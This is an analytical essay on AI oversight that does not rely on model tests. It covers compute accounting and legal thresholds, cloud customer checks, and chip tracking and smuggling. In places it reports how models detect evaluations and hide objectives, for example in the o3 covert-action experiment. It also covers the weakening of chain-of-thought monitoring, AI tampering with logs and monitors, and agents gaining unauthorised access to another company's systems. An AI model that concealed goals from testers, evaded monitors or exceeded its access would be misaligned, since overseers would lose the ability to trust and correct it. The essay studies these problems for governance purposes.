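# Overseeing AI without relying on tests of the model: compute records, audits, incident reports, monitoring and developer conduct

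## The claim that overseers are blind without tests of the model

AI oversight means judging, from outside the team that builds an AI system, whether the system is safe and whether its developer behaves responsibly. Overseers include regulators, auditors, insurers, courts and legislatures. Some of their evidence comes from the model, the trained program that turns an input into text, code or actions. People test the model by setting it tasks and scoring the results, or they examine its inner computations. Other evidence, called outside signals, is information about the system or its developer that overseers can get without anyone testing the model or examining its internals. It includes records of the computing power used in training, observations of data centres, audits of how a company works, accident reports, logs of the system in use, and the conduct of managers and staff.

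Several researchers argue that overseers who have only outside signals are close to blind. Parts of their argument are right, and much government policy already centres on testing.

### Evaluations, interpretability and the law

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model tasks or prompts and scores its behaviour. *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study by the Ada Lovelace Institute that draws on interviews with 16 experts, identifies benchmarking and red teaming as the two most common forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that yields a score, so people can compare models. A red team is a group that attacks the system to find its flaws. Neither method shows why the model answered as it did.

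Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A model computes its answer using long series of numbers, called activations, and researchers look among them for patterns that match something a person would recognise, such as a refusal or a lie. One of the simplest tools is the linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether, say, an answer is deceptive. This work needs access to the model's internals, known as "white-box" access. Most outside testers have only "black-box" access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. Evaluations and interpretability together make up model-level assurance.

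Governments rely on tests of models to oversee AI. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models. A guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, counts 11 jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar bodies that test models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for government tests of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised a clear picture of what frontier systems can and cannot do, based on two years of government-led testing.

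Tests are attractive because their results, unlike accident reports, can arrive before anyone gets hurt. Car makers, for example, crash-test cars before selling them. But test results may still come too late. Under many schemes, testing waits until a model's release, and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself.

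### The argument in four steps

Put as strongly as possible, the blindness claim runs like this:

1. What an overseer needs to know is what the model would do, including in situations that have not yet arisen.
2. Only the model's behaviour under test, or its internal computations, can reveal what it would do.
3. An institution that has neither kind of evidence therefore does not know what the model would do.
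4. An institution that does not know what the model would do cannot oversee it.

Each step of this argument has some merit. Past conduct does not settle the matter, because a model that has gone a year without incident may do damage once a customer connects it to a bank account. Two companies can use the same amount of computing power and produce one model that refuses to help build a weapon and another that helps. An auditor can confirm that a developer held every meeting its safety policy requires, but the model may still be dangerous. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a comparison of several regulatory systems, raises this last concern, warning that where people lack insight into an AI's behaviour, governance may be reduced to formal compliance without real control.

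Hardly anyone defends all four steps together, though. Researchers defend pieces of the argument, and some of them reject its conclusion.

### What the defenders have shown

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) dispute the comparison between AI safety tests and car crash tests. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they know from physics which variables matter. Nobody has such a theory for language models, so passing on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee passing on another. To measure this, they took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark whose categories come from government regulations and company policies. They produced 20 versions of each request, with the same content but different formatting, and gave them to 11 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers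 adjusted during training). Another AI model judged the 35,200 answers. Changing a few characters, for instance from lower to upper case, could make a model give instructions it had otherwise refused to give. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5% across versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20%.

That is good evidence against trusting a single score, but much weaker evidence that an overseer can learn nothing from testing, since the models were small by the standards of 2026 and the researchers found the fault by running a better test. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that nobody can predict the model's behaviour from current tests, but they think regulators can still oversee its use by sorting applications by their stakes. In high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis or legal decisions, a human expert would stay involved and auditors would check real-world outputs.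 In low-risk uses, people would get warnings and disclaimers. An overseer can impose these measures without having a benchmark score or looking inside the model.

A narrower and, I would say, harder version of the claim needs no assumption about sloppy benchmarks.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, ask which claims each kind of evidence can support. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to measure bias and to show that a model has a capability, since a model that writes a working cyberattack in a test can write one. But tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

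Let H be the hypothesis that the model has a hidden objective and R a clean test record. After a clean record, the odds on H equal the prior odds multiplied by P(R | H) / P(R | not H). Suppose that a model without the objective always passes. If a model with the objective also always passes, the ratio is 1 and the overseer has learned nothing from the tests. If it instead has a 90% chance of escaping detection in each of 20 independent tests, it passes them all with probability 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 0.12, and a clean record cuts the odds on H roughly eightfold. But the tests may not be independent. If the model can recognize all of them by the same clue, 20 passes are little more evidence than one. Much of the dispute over evaluations is about how well models conceal their objectives and how similar the tests look to them.

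Seth and Sankarapu also rank access to a model on a five-level scale that starts with observing behaviour. They define the "audit gap" as the distance between the level a law's evidence assumes and the level independent verifiers routinely reach. All seven of the laws and frameworks they examine most closely have such a gap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, does worst, and Singapore's AI Verify does best because many of its claims break down into parts that people can test. Seth and Sankarapu admit that the ratings involve judgement, and they checked only four of their 21 instruments against the primary legal text.

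Seth and Sankarapu do not expect interpretability alone to close the gap today. In one set of experiments, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but they relied on access that independent verifiers do not have under current law. This complicates the blindness claim, because it means that institutions that do test models are partly blind too. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if oversight bodies were found to routinely accept evidence about a developer's processes as sufficient for claims that catastrophic risks are absent.

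A model that hides something only from testers must be able to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with the organisation AVERI, gathers evidence that models can tell the difference. In one experiment, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages speculating that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%; when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary black-box test would therefore have made the model look better behaved than it is. Apollo wants outside evaluators to receive the raw reasoning text, the activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the tools that developers use to suppress a model's awareness of tests.

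Apollo evaluates models for developers, so it has a stake in the answer, and its argument concerns loss of control rather than oversight in general. Its programme has since widened. In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that independent evaluators work inside the developer and check, among other things, whether monitors cover every internal use of the developer's models. Nobody can check that by examining a model, because it depends on what the company does.

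Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, comes to the problem from political theory. Oversight, Rost argues, presupposes that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee, and this stops holding as the system's abilities outgrow theirs. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect; AI capabilities offer nothing comparable to count. Rost compares six arrangements and finds a different kind of opacity in each:

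| Opacity | What blocks the overseer | Would disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps a comprehensible system secret | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much to review | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal principles into technical rules | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nothing corresponds to a physical count | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects the evaluation and adapts | No |
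| Self-referential | The developer sets, runs and interprets its own checks | No |

The self-referential case supports the blindness claim less than it seems to. It lacks a body outside the company with the power to demand answers, and a legislature can create one without any advance in testing. Rost's ratings are consistent with this. The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the best access to frontier models of any public body, yet it fails on "corrigibility", the ability to correct or halt a system, because it cannot block a release. The US Food and Drug Administration gets the top mark for accountability, partly because of public reviews, a database of adverse events and the power to order recalls. One person made these ratings, on six cases, and Rost says the sample cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

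*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) replies most directly to this argument by distinguishing between explaining a system and authorising its use. It argues that people do not need to know how a model works where they can check its outputs independently, and that such knowledge is not enough where nobody has limited what the system may do, monitors it, or can withdraw it.

### Four jobs that share the name oversight

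Much of the disagreement comes from what "oversight" means. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses the word to mean auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. If oversight means examining the model's behaviour, an institution that cannot do so fails at oversight almost by definition. Public institutions do more than examine models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, assesses a country's readiness on six dimensions, and lists technical evaluation separately from verification, early warning and accountability. To judge the claim that overseers are blind without tests, it helps to divide their work into four jobs: noticing that something is happening, deciding where to look, assigning responsibility, and certifying that a system is safe.

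Noticing what is happening is the least demanding part of oversight. An overseer can learn that a company is training an unusually large model, or that an AI agent has broken into someone's computers, without predicting what a model will do next. Policy proposals favour computing power for this reason, because people can detect and count it in ways they cannot with capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that existing policies often assume controls on computing power are feasible without demonstrating it.

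Indicators can be quite inaccurate and still help overseers decide where to look. A tax office, for example, uses crude indicators to pick returns to audit, and a wrong pick wastes only an inspection. Evaluations also work best for deciding where to look. The Ada Lovelace Institute ranked their regulatory uses by how workable they were in 2024. Exploring risks in general came first, investigating a particular model or company came second, and licensing models for release came last.

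Assigning responsibility is more contested. A court can hold a haulage firm liable for skipping brake checks without establishing what the driver was thinking, and some scholars would aim AI regulation at companies instead of models for similar reasons. But Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They were writing after a summer in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their argument is strongest where blame depends on why an agent acted as it did, and weaker where it depends on what managers knew and whether they took precautions, because emails and logs can settle that.

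The claim that overseers are blind without tests is strongest for certification. Certifying a system as safe is a statement about every situation it may meet. Counts of chips or accidents cannot support a statement that broad, but neither can tests. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's footnotes, 13 of the 16 interviewees held that evaluations can show a model to be unsafe but cannot prove it safe. For the most serious risks, then, an institution that adds tests to its outside signals is better informed but still cannot certify a system as safe.

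### Three questions to put to any outside signal

Usefulness for some jobs does not make a signal trustworthy. Three questions expose most of the weaknesses.

1. What does this evidence allow one to infer?
2. Who produces it, and who could falsify it?
3. Can the AI system itself alter it?

Overseers are less likely to read too much into a signal if they ask what they can infer from it. They can use a record of computing power to infer the size of a training run, and perhaps to guess roughly how capable the model is, but not to infer anything about the model's objectives.

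Regulators have long had to consider who produces their evidence. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that 11 million of its vehicles carried software to cheat on emissions tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the case, in which the company controlled the product being tested, as a warning to AI regulators. AI developers hold most of the logs, incident files and compute accounts that an overseer would want to see, and they have commercial reasons to present them well.

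Overseers of AI have to ask whether the system could tamper with the records they rely on, especially if it is more capable than they are. Inspectors of cars and factories never faced this question. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the problem in reviewing a structured argument that Google DeepMind's models could not successfully scheme against their developers. If AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that will later watch AI systems, oversight becomes another target for them to attack. But AI systems also leave extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes can make their work easier to audit than a human's. These logs are most useful when the system they describe cannot edit them.

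### A borderline case: the chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and they increasingly have other AI systems read it for signs of misconduct. It doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a monitor can read it during real use, without running a test or having access to activations, but the model being monitored writes it.

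*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for the AI Security Institute based on 25 expert interviews, calls a model's chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal now available. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) had recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring, while warning that it misses some misbehaviour and may prove fragile.

Later evidence supports this warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two imperfect proxies for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing its reasoning down, and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that had learned to predict text better also reasoned better without writing, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI expects this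 reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports, from tests of frontier models before release, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

Reading the chain of thought therefore counts as monitoring a system in use, but the AI system can alter that reasoning. An overseer who finds a plan to deceive in it has strong grounds to investigate, but should take little reassurance from reasoning that looks innocent, and even less if the developer chooses which passages to hand over.

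## Counting the computing power used in training

An AI system has almost no influence over how many calculations were used to train it, although it can shape its written reasoning. To train a language model, a developer has it predict the next piece of a text, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, over trillions of pieces of text. Specialised chips do this as arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

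A developer can estimate that total before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips and plan the run. The EU's AI Act relies on this. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company estimates the total before the main training run (pre-training). If the estimate passes the legal threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. A regulator can therefore learn about a model before it is finished and ready to test.

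The count also doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, since recognising a test doesn't change how many chips ran or for how many days. AI agents that help run a data centre might be able to edit its logs, but they would find it harder to edit the invoices in another company's accounts. For now, the bigger weakness is that the developer does the counting.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives four reasons why regulators like to use training compute as a measure. It correlates with capability, and developers know it before they release a model. Outsiders such as cloud companies can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Because it tracks cost, rules based on it fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

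### Two ways to do the sum

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers split text. The architecture-based method needs only those two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For the invented model:

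6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

D counts tokens again each time the model reads them. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For these models, P should be the number of parameters used per token, or the compute estimate will be too high.

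The hardware-based method starts from the data centre:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L the time they run, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips reach on average. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose the company used 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second for 52 days, or about 4.49 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

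10,000 × (4.49 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The two methods draw on different records, so each can be used to check the other. Erben and colleagues list checking that they agree as one way to verify a declared total. Utilisation is the easiest figure to falsify. If the company told a regulator that its chips had run at 20% utilisation, the hardware total would drop to 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. To make the architecture total match, the company would also have to lie about the size of the model or the amount of text.

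Estimates made in good faith also vary. The European Commission lets providers choose their method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. Within that margin, the true figure for the invented run could be between about 1.3 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^25.

### The thresholds in current law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and it stayed the same after the amendments of summer 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. Above the threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Training compute can be calculated without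 using the model, and in the EU it determines which models must be tested.

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it carries the burden of proof. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the European Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

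California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much computing power. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

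New York has brought its RAISE Act into line with California's law. The act originally covered models only if their compute had also cost more than $100 million, plus any model derived from a frontier model by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. An amendment removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois and a draft federal bill use the same definition as California, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

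The hypothetical training run used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold and less than a fifth of California's. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission but would not count as a frontier developer under California law. The developer would have to run the same 10,000 chips for about 289 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Neither number marks a known point at which models become dangerous. The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, when no model on the market had been trained with that much computing power. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but by then the number already appeared in state bills.

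### What belongs in the total

The formulas give the computing power used in one training run. A frontier model comes from many runs, including failed experiments, the training of other models that generated training data, and rounds of reinforcement learning after pre-training. Whether a developer crosses a threshold can depend on which of these runs it has to count.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting nearly everything a developer spends on computation during a project. Their main worry is that developers could game the rules by moving work into exempt activities. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches.

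One example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million. Much of its ability came from distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The $6 million did not include the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek did not publish that cost.

The Commission's rules and California's are both narrower than what Casper and colleagues want, in different places:

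| Activity | Casper and colleagues | European Commission | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Synthetic data (text that a model generates for training) | Count | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | No explicit rule |
| Teacher models | Count | Leave out | No explicit rule |
| Discarded runs | Count | Leave out if only lessons for the staff carry over | No explicit rule |
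| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Leave out | Leave out | No explicit rule |

Everyone agrees that computing power used for reinforcement learning counts. Reinforcement learning matters more than it did when legislators first chose these thresholds, because developers now put much more work into training after the first run. The Commission also counts the computing power used to generate synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computing power used for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10.

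The exemption for teacher models is harder to defend, because the Act's duties concern models that a company places on the EU market. A developer could train a very large teacher, keep it for internal use, and sell only a student whose official compute total is modest. The exemption does avoid counting the teacher's operations again for every student, and if the company sells the teacher, the teacher's own total can trigger the rules.

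Suppose a developer's main run uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, and related work uses another 30%, or 2.4 × 10^24, for a total of 1.04 × 10^25. If the related work was reinforcement learning or generating private synthetic data, it counts, and the model crosses the threshold. If it was training a teacher model or running experiments that were later abandoned, the official total stays at 8 × 10^24 and the provider has nothing to notify, even though it used the same number of chips for the same time. The Commission's error margin is also 30%, so a developer may estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines reduce this problem by telling providers below the threshold to keep tracking their actual use and to notify later if they cross it.

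Casper and colleagues want developers to file an itemised, auditable account rather than a single number, with a reason for every estimate and exemption, much as companies file financial statements. An overseer could then recalculate the total under its own definition. Casper and colleagues would exempt open models and data that a developer obtains free from others, since nobody can reliably trace the computing power used to make them. But they suggest counting the computing power behind anything the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and leave the earlier training out of its total.

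Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and for money, either of which would trigger the rules. Developers can trade one against the other, because generating text with a machine takes a lot of computation but costs less than paying people to write it. New York's original law instead made cost a second condition that a model had to meet to be covered, so dropping that condition widened the law. Casper and colleagues offer principles, not a finished standard, and they expect grey areas to remain, such as basic research that later helps with several models.

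### Customer identification by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips. The company that owns the chips bills for their use and has its own record of who used how many and for how long, so a developer could hide a training run only if that company helped or did not know about it.

Proposals for customer identification borrow from the rule that a bank must know whose money it holds. A cloud provider would verify who the customer is and who controls it, record the chips and hours it used, and report customers whose use passes some limit. The provider would not need to look at the customer's data or code. The invented run took 10,000 chips for 52 days, about 12.5 million chip-hours. Even at full utilisation, those chips could have done at most 4.5 × 10^25 operations. On this hardware, 10^25 operations take at least 2.8 million chip-hours, so a provider could ignore any customer well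 below that.

The United States began to build such a system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes duties under President Biden's executive order to report large data centres, frontier training runs and large computing jobs that foreign customers ran with American cloud companies. The paper also proposes giving auditors regular, anonymised reports on how the largest data centres are used. The order has since been revoked, which removed the clearest legal basis for the reporting duties.

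The order's trigger for data centres shows how hard such limits are to set. It applied to sites with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). The invented company's 10,000 chips have a tenth of that capacity, yet at 40% utilisation they exceed the EU's threshold in 29 days.

Customer records have other gaps. A developer can divide its work among several providers, or rent through companies that appear unconnected, so that no single provider has a record of all the work. This problem is limited while large training runs need their chips close together, but it grows as developers learn to train across distant sites. Billing records also don't distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model for its users. The largest developers may own their data centres, in which case no separate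 provider has records to compare with the developer's. Overseers then need physical evidence, such as power use or inspection findings, to check what the company declares.

### How well compute stands in for danger

Even if the compute total is right, an overseer still has to decide what it means. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that rules with nested proxies tend to drift from their purpose.

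Decent evidence supports the first link, from compute to capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls steadily as developers add compute and data. Caputo notes that this error tracks practical ability reasonably well, but that models sometimes show abilities nobody had forecast.

The second link is looser, since a chess program can use as much compute as a chatbot without posing a threat. The Biden order reflected this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general one.

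Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the broader case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Better algorithms, distillation and extra computation at inference have since strengthened this criticism.

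Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Take a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today, and assume the rate holds for two years:

- At a factor of 3, it would need 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.
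- At a factor of 60, it would need 10^26 ÷ 3,600, or about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

In the first case, the model is far below California's threshold and barely above the EU's, and the invented company could train it in about a month. In the second, it falls below even 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to regard a language model as general-purpose, and the company could train it in under two hours. The two results differ by a factor of 400, which shows how little anyone knows about how long a fixed threshold will stay useful. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of capping training runs, suggests that compute-based governance would eventually become infeasible if the trend continued.

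Distillation has the same effect without any general advance in algorithms, because the student model gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Maldonado points out that developers can also compress a large model or prune parts of it, so models with identical capabilities may fall under different rules. The EU can still cover a capable student model by designating it. California's definition depends on compute alone, and New York deleted its clause on distillation, the one provision written for this case.

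Training compute does not include the computation a model uses at inference, after training has ended. Reasoning models improve their answers by working on a question for longer. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the invented model uses about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. A 100-token reply takes 4 × 10^13 operations, and a 100,000-token chain of reasoning takes 4 × 10^16, a thousand times more. The longer output may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot, but the model's training compute is 1.8 × 10^25 operations in both cases.

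Caputo argued in early 2025 that this would undermine laws built around pre-training. The argument relied partly on reports, now outdated, that pre-training had stopped producing gains, but the point about inference doesn't depend on them. Erben and colleagues, who defend thresholds, concede that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They also mention that self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts, makes training harder to distinguish from use. Counting inference compute would require monitoring systems after release, which is a different kind of oversight.

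### Choosing whom to examine

Defenders of thresholds reply to these objections that a threshold should only select developers for scrutiny, and that the scrutiny should then measure the risk. Belfield accepts that regulating by capability would be more direct, but notes that people often discover a model's capabilities only after its training or even after its release. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over time.

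This answers part of the criticism well, because an overseer needs only a rough ordering to select the leading models. Better algorithms change that ordering less than they change the absolute numbers, since the companies with the most chips can use the same improvements. Maldonado would replace compute with a definition based on capabilities, kept up to date by the US government's testing centre. But applying that definition requires testing the model, which brings back every difficulty with evaluations and loses the early warning that compute provides.

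Defenders of this reply must also support updating the thresholds, which so far have not changed. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, at which point the threshold would no longer pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced. The problem is closer in Europe. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that by April 2026 tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Commission can amend the figure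 itself. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Raising the compute threshold would cover fewer models but still miss small ones that are dangerous, and lowering it to catch those would also cover hundreds that are not. California's legislators tried to address both problems in 2024 while drafting SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the May version added any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, to catch efficient newcomers. The final version dropped that clause and added a minimum cost of $100 million, to exclude cheap models. The EU handles both problems better by combining a compute threshold with a power to designate individual models, provided that the Commission notices the small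 models that deserve attention.

Selection by compute also requires every large run to appear in the ranking. Erben and colleagues treat checking for missing runs as a separate task from checking declared totals. An auditor can test a declared total against the developer's own records, but can't do this if the developer declares nothing.

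## Observing chips and data centres from outside

A developer has to house, power and cool its chips even if it declares nothing. An overseer can look for physical signs of this and compare them with what a company or a foreign government has declared. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK all still relied on companies' own figures in April 2026, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

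Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four checks. They have in mind projects that use thousands of chips for months, and an opponent as capable as a state. The overseer has to establish that:

1. the chips did the work their owner declared;
2. the models, data and code involved comply with the rules;
3. known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work;
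4. nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

Checking compliance with the rules usually means testing the model, but physical evidence can help with the other checks. Someone trying to cheat will exploit the weakest check. If three checks would each expose a violation 90% of the time, but the search for hidden chips would do so only 30% of the time, the whole system has about a 30% chance of catching them.

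### Production, sales and smuggling

The supply chain is most concentrated at the start. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, and three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) dominated advanced production. Outsiders can estimate output from company accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter, which Nvidia could not falsify without misleading its investors. It splits that revenue among chip models, divides by estimated prices and compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025.

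Sales totals do not show where the chips ended up. Customs records help a little, though smugglers try to stay out of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses these records to estimate how many AI chips each country has.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The analysts added up the chips that indictments and press reports described as leaving legal channels, then scaled up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. Some press reports feed both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The result also depends heavily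 on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which the analysts guess is between 10% and 80%. The alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000. For 2024, CNAS (2025), an American think tank, gave a median estimate of around 140,000 chips.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how overseers might use a simple chip count. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites covered only about 86,000. A gap of 50,000 chips is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that chips often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. He acknowledged that smuggling happens but said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang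 acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect the boxes, and Nvidia's top lawyer then put it on a no-sale list. Nvidia was inspecting a customer from which it had earned billions of dollars.

### Tracking where each chip is

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. A registry could give every advanced chip an ID and record each change of owner until the chip is destroyed.

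A chip could also help verify its own location. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. The weakness is that someone who extracts the private key can use a computer in a permitted country to answer for a chip that is somewhere else.

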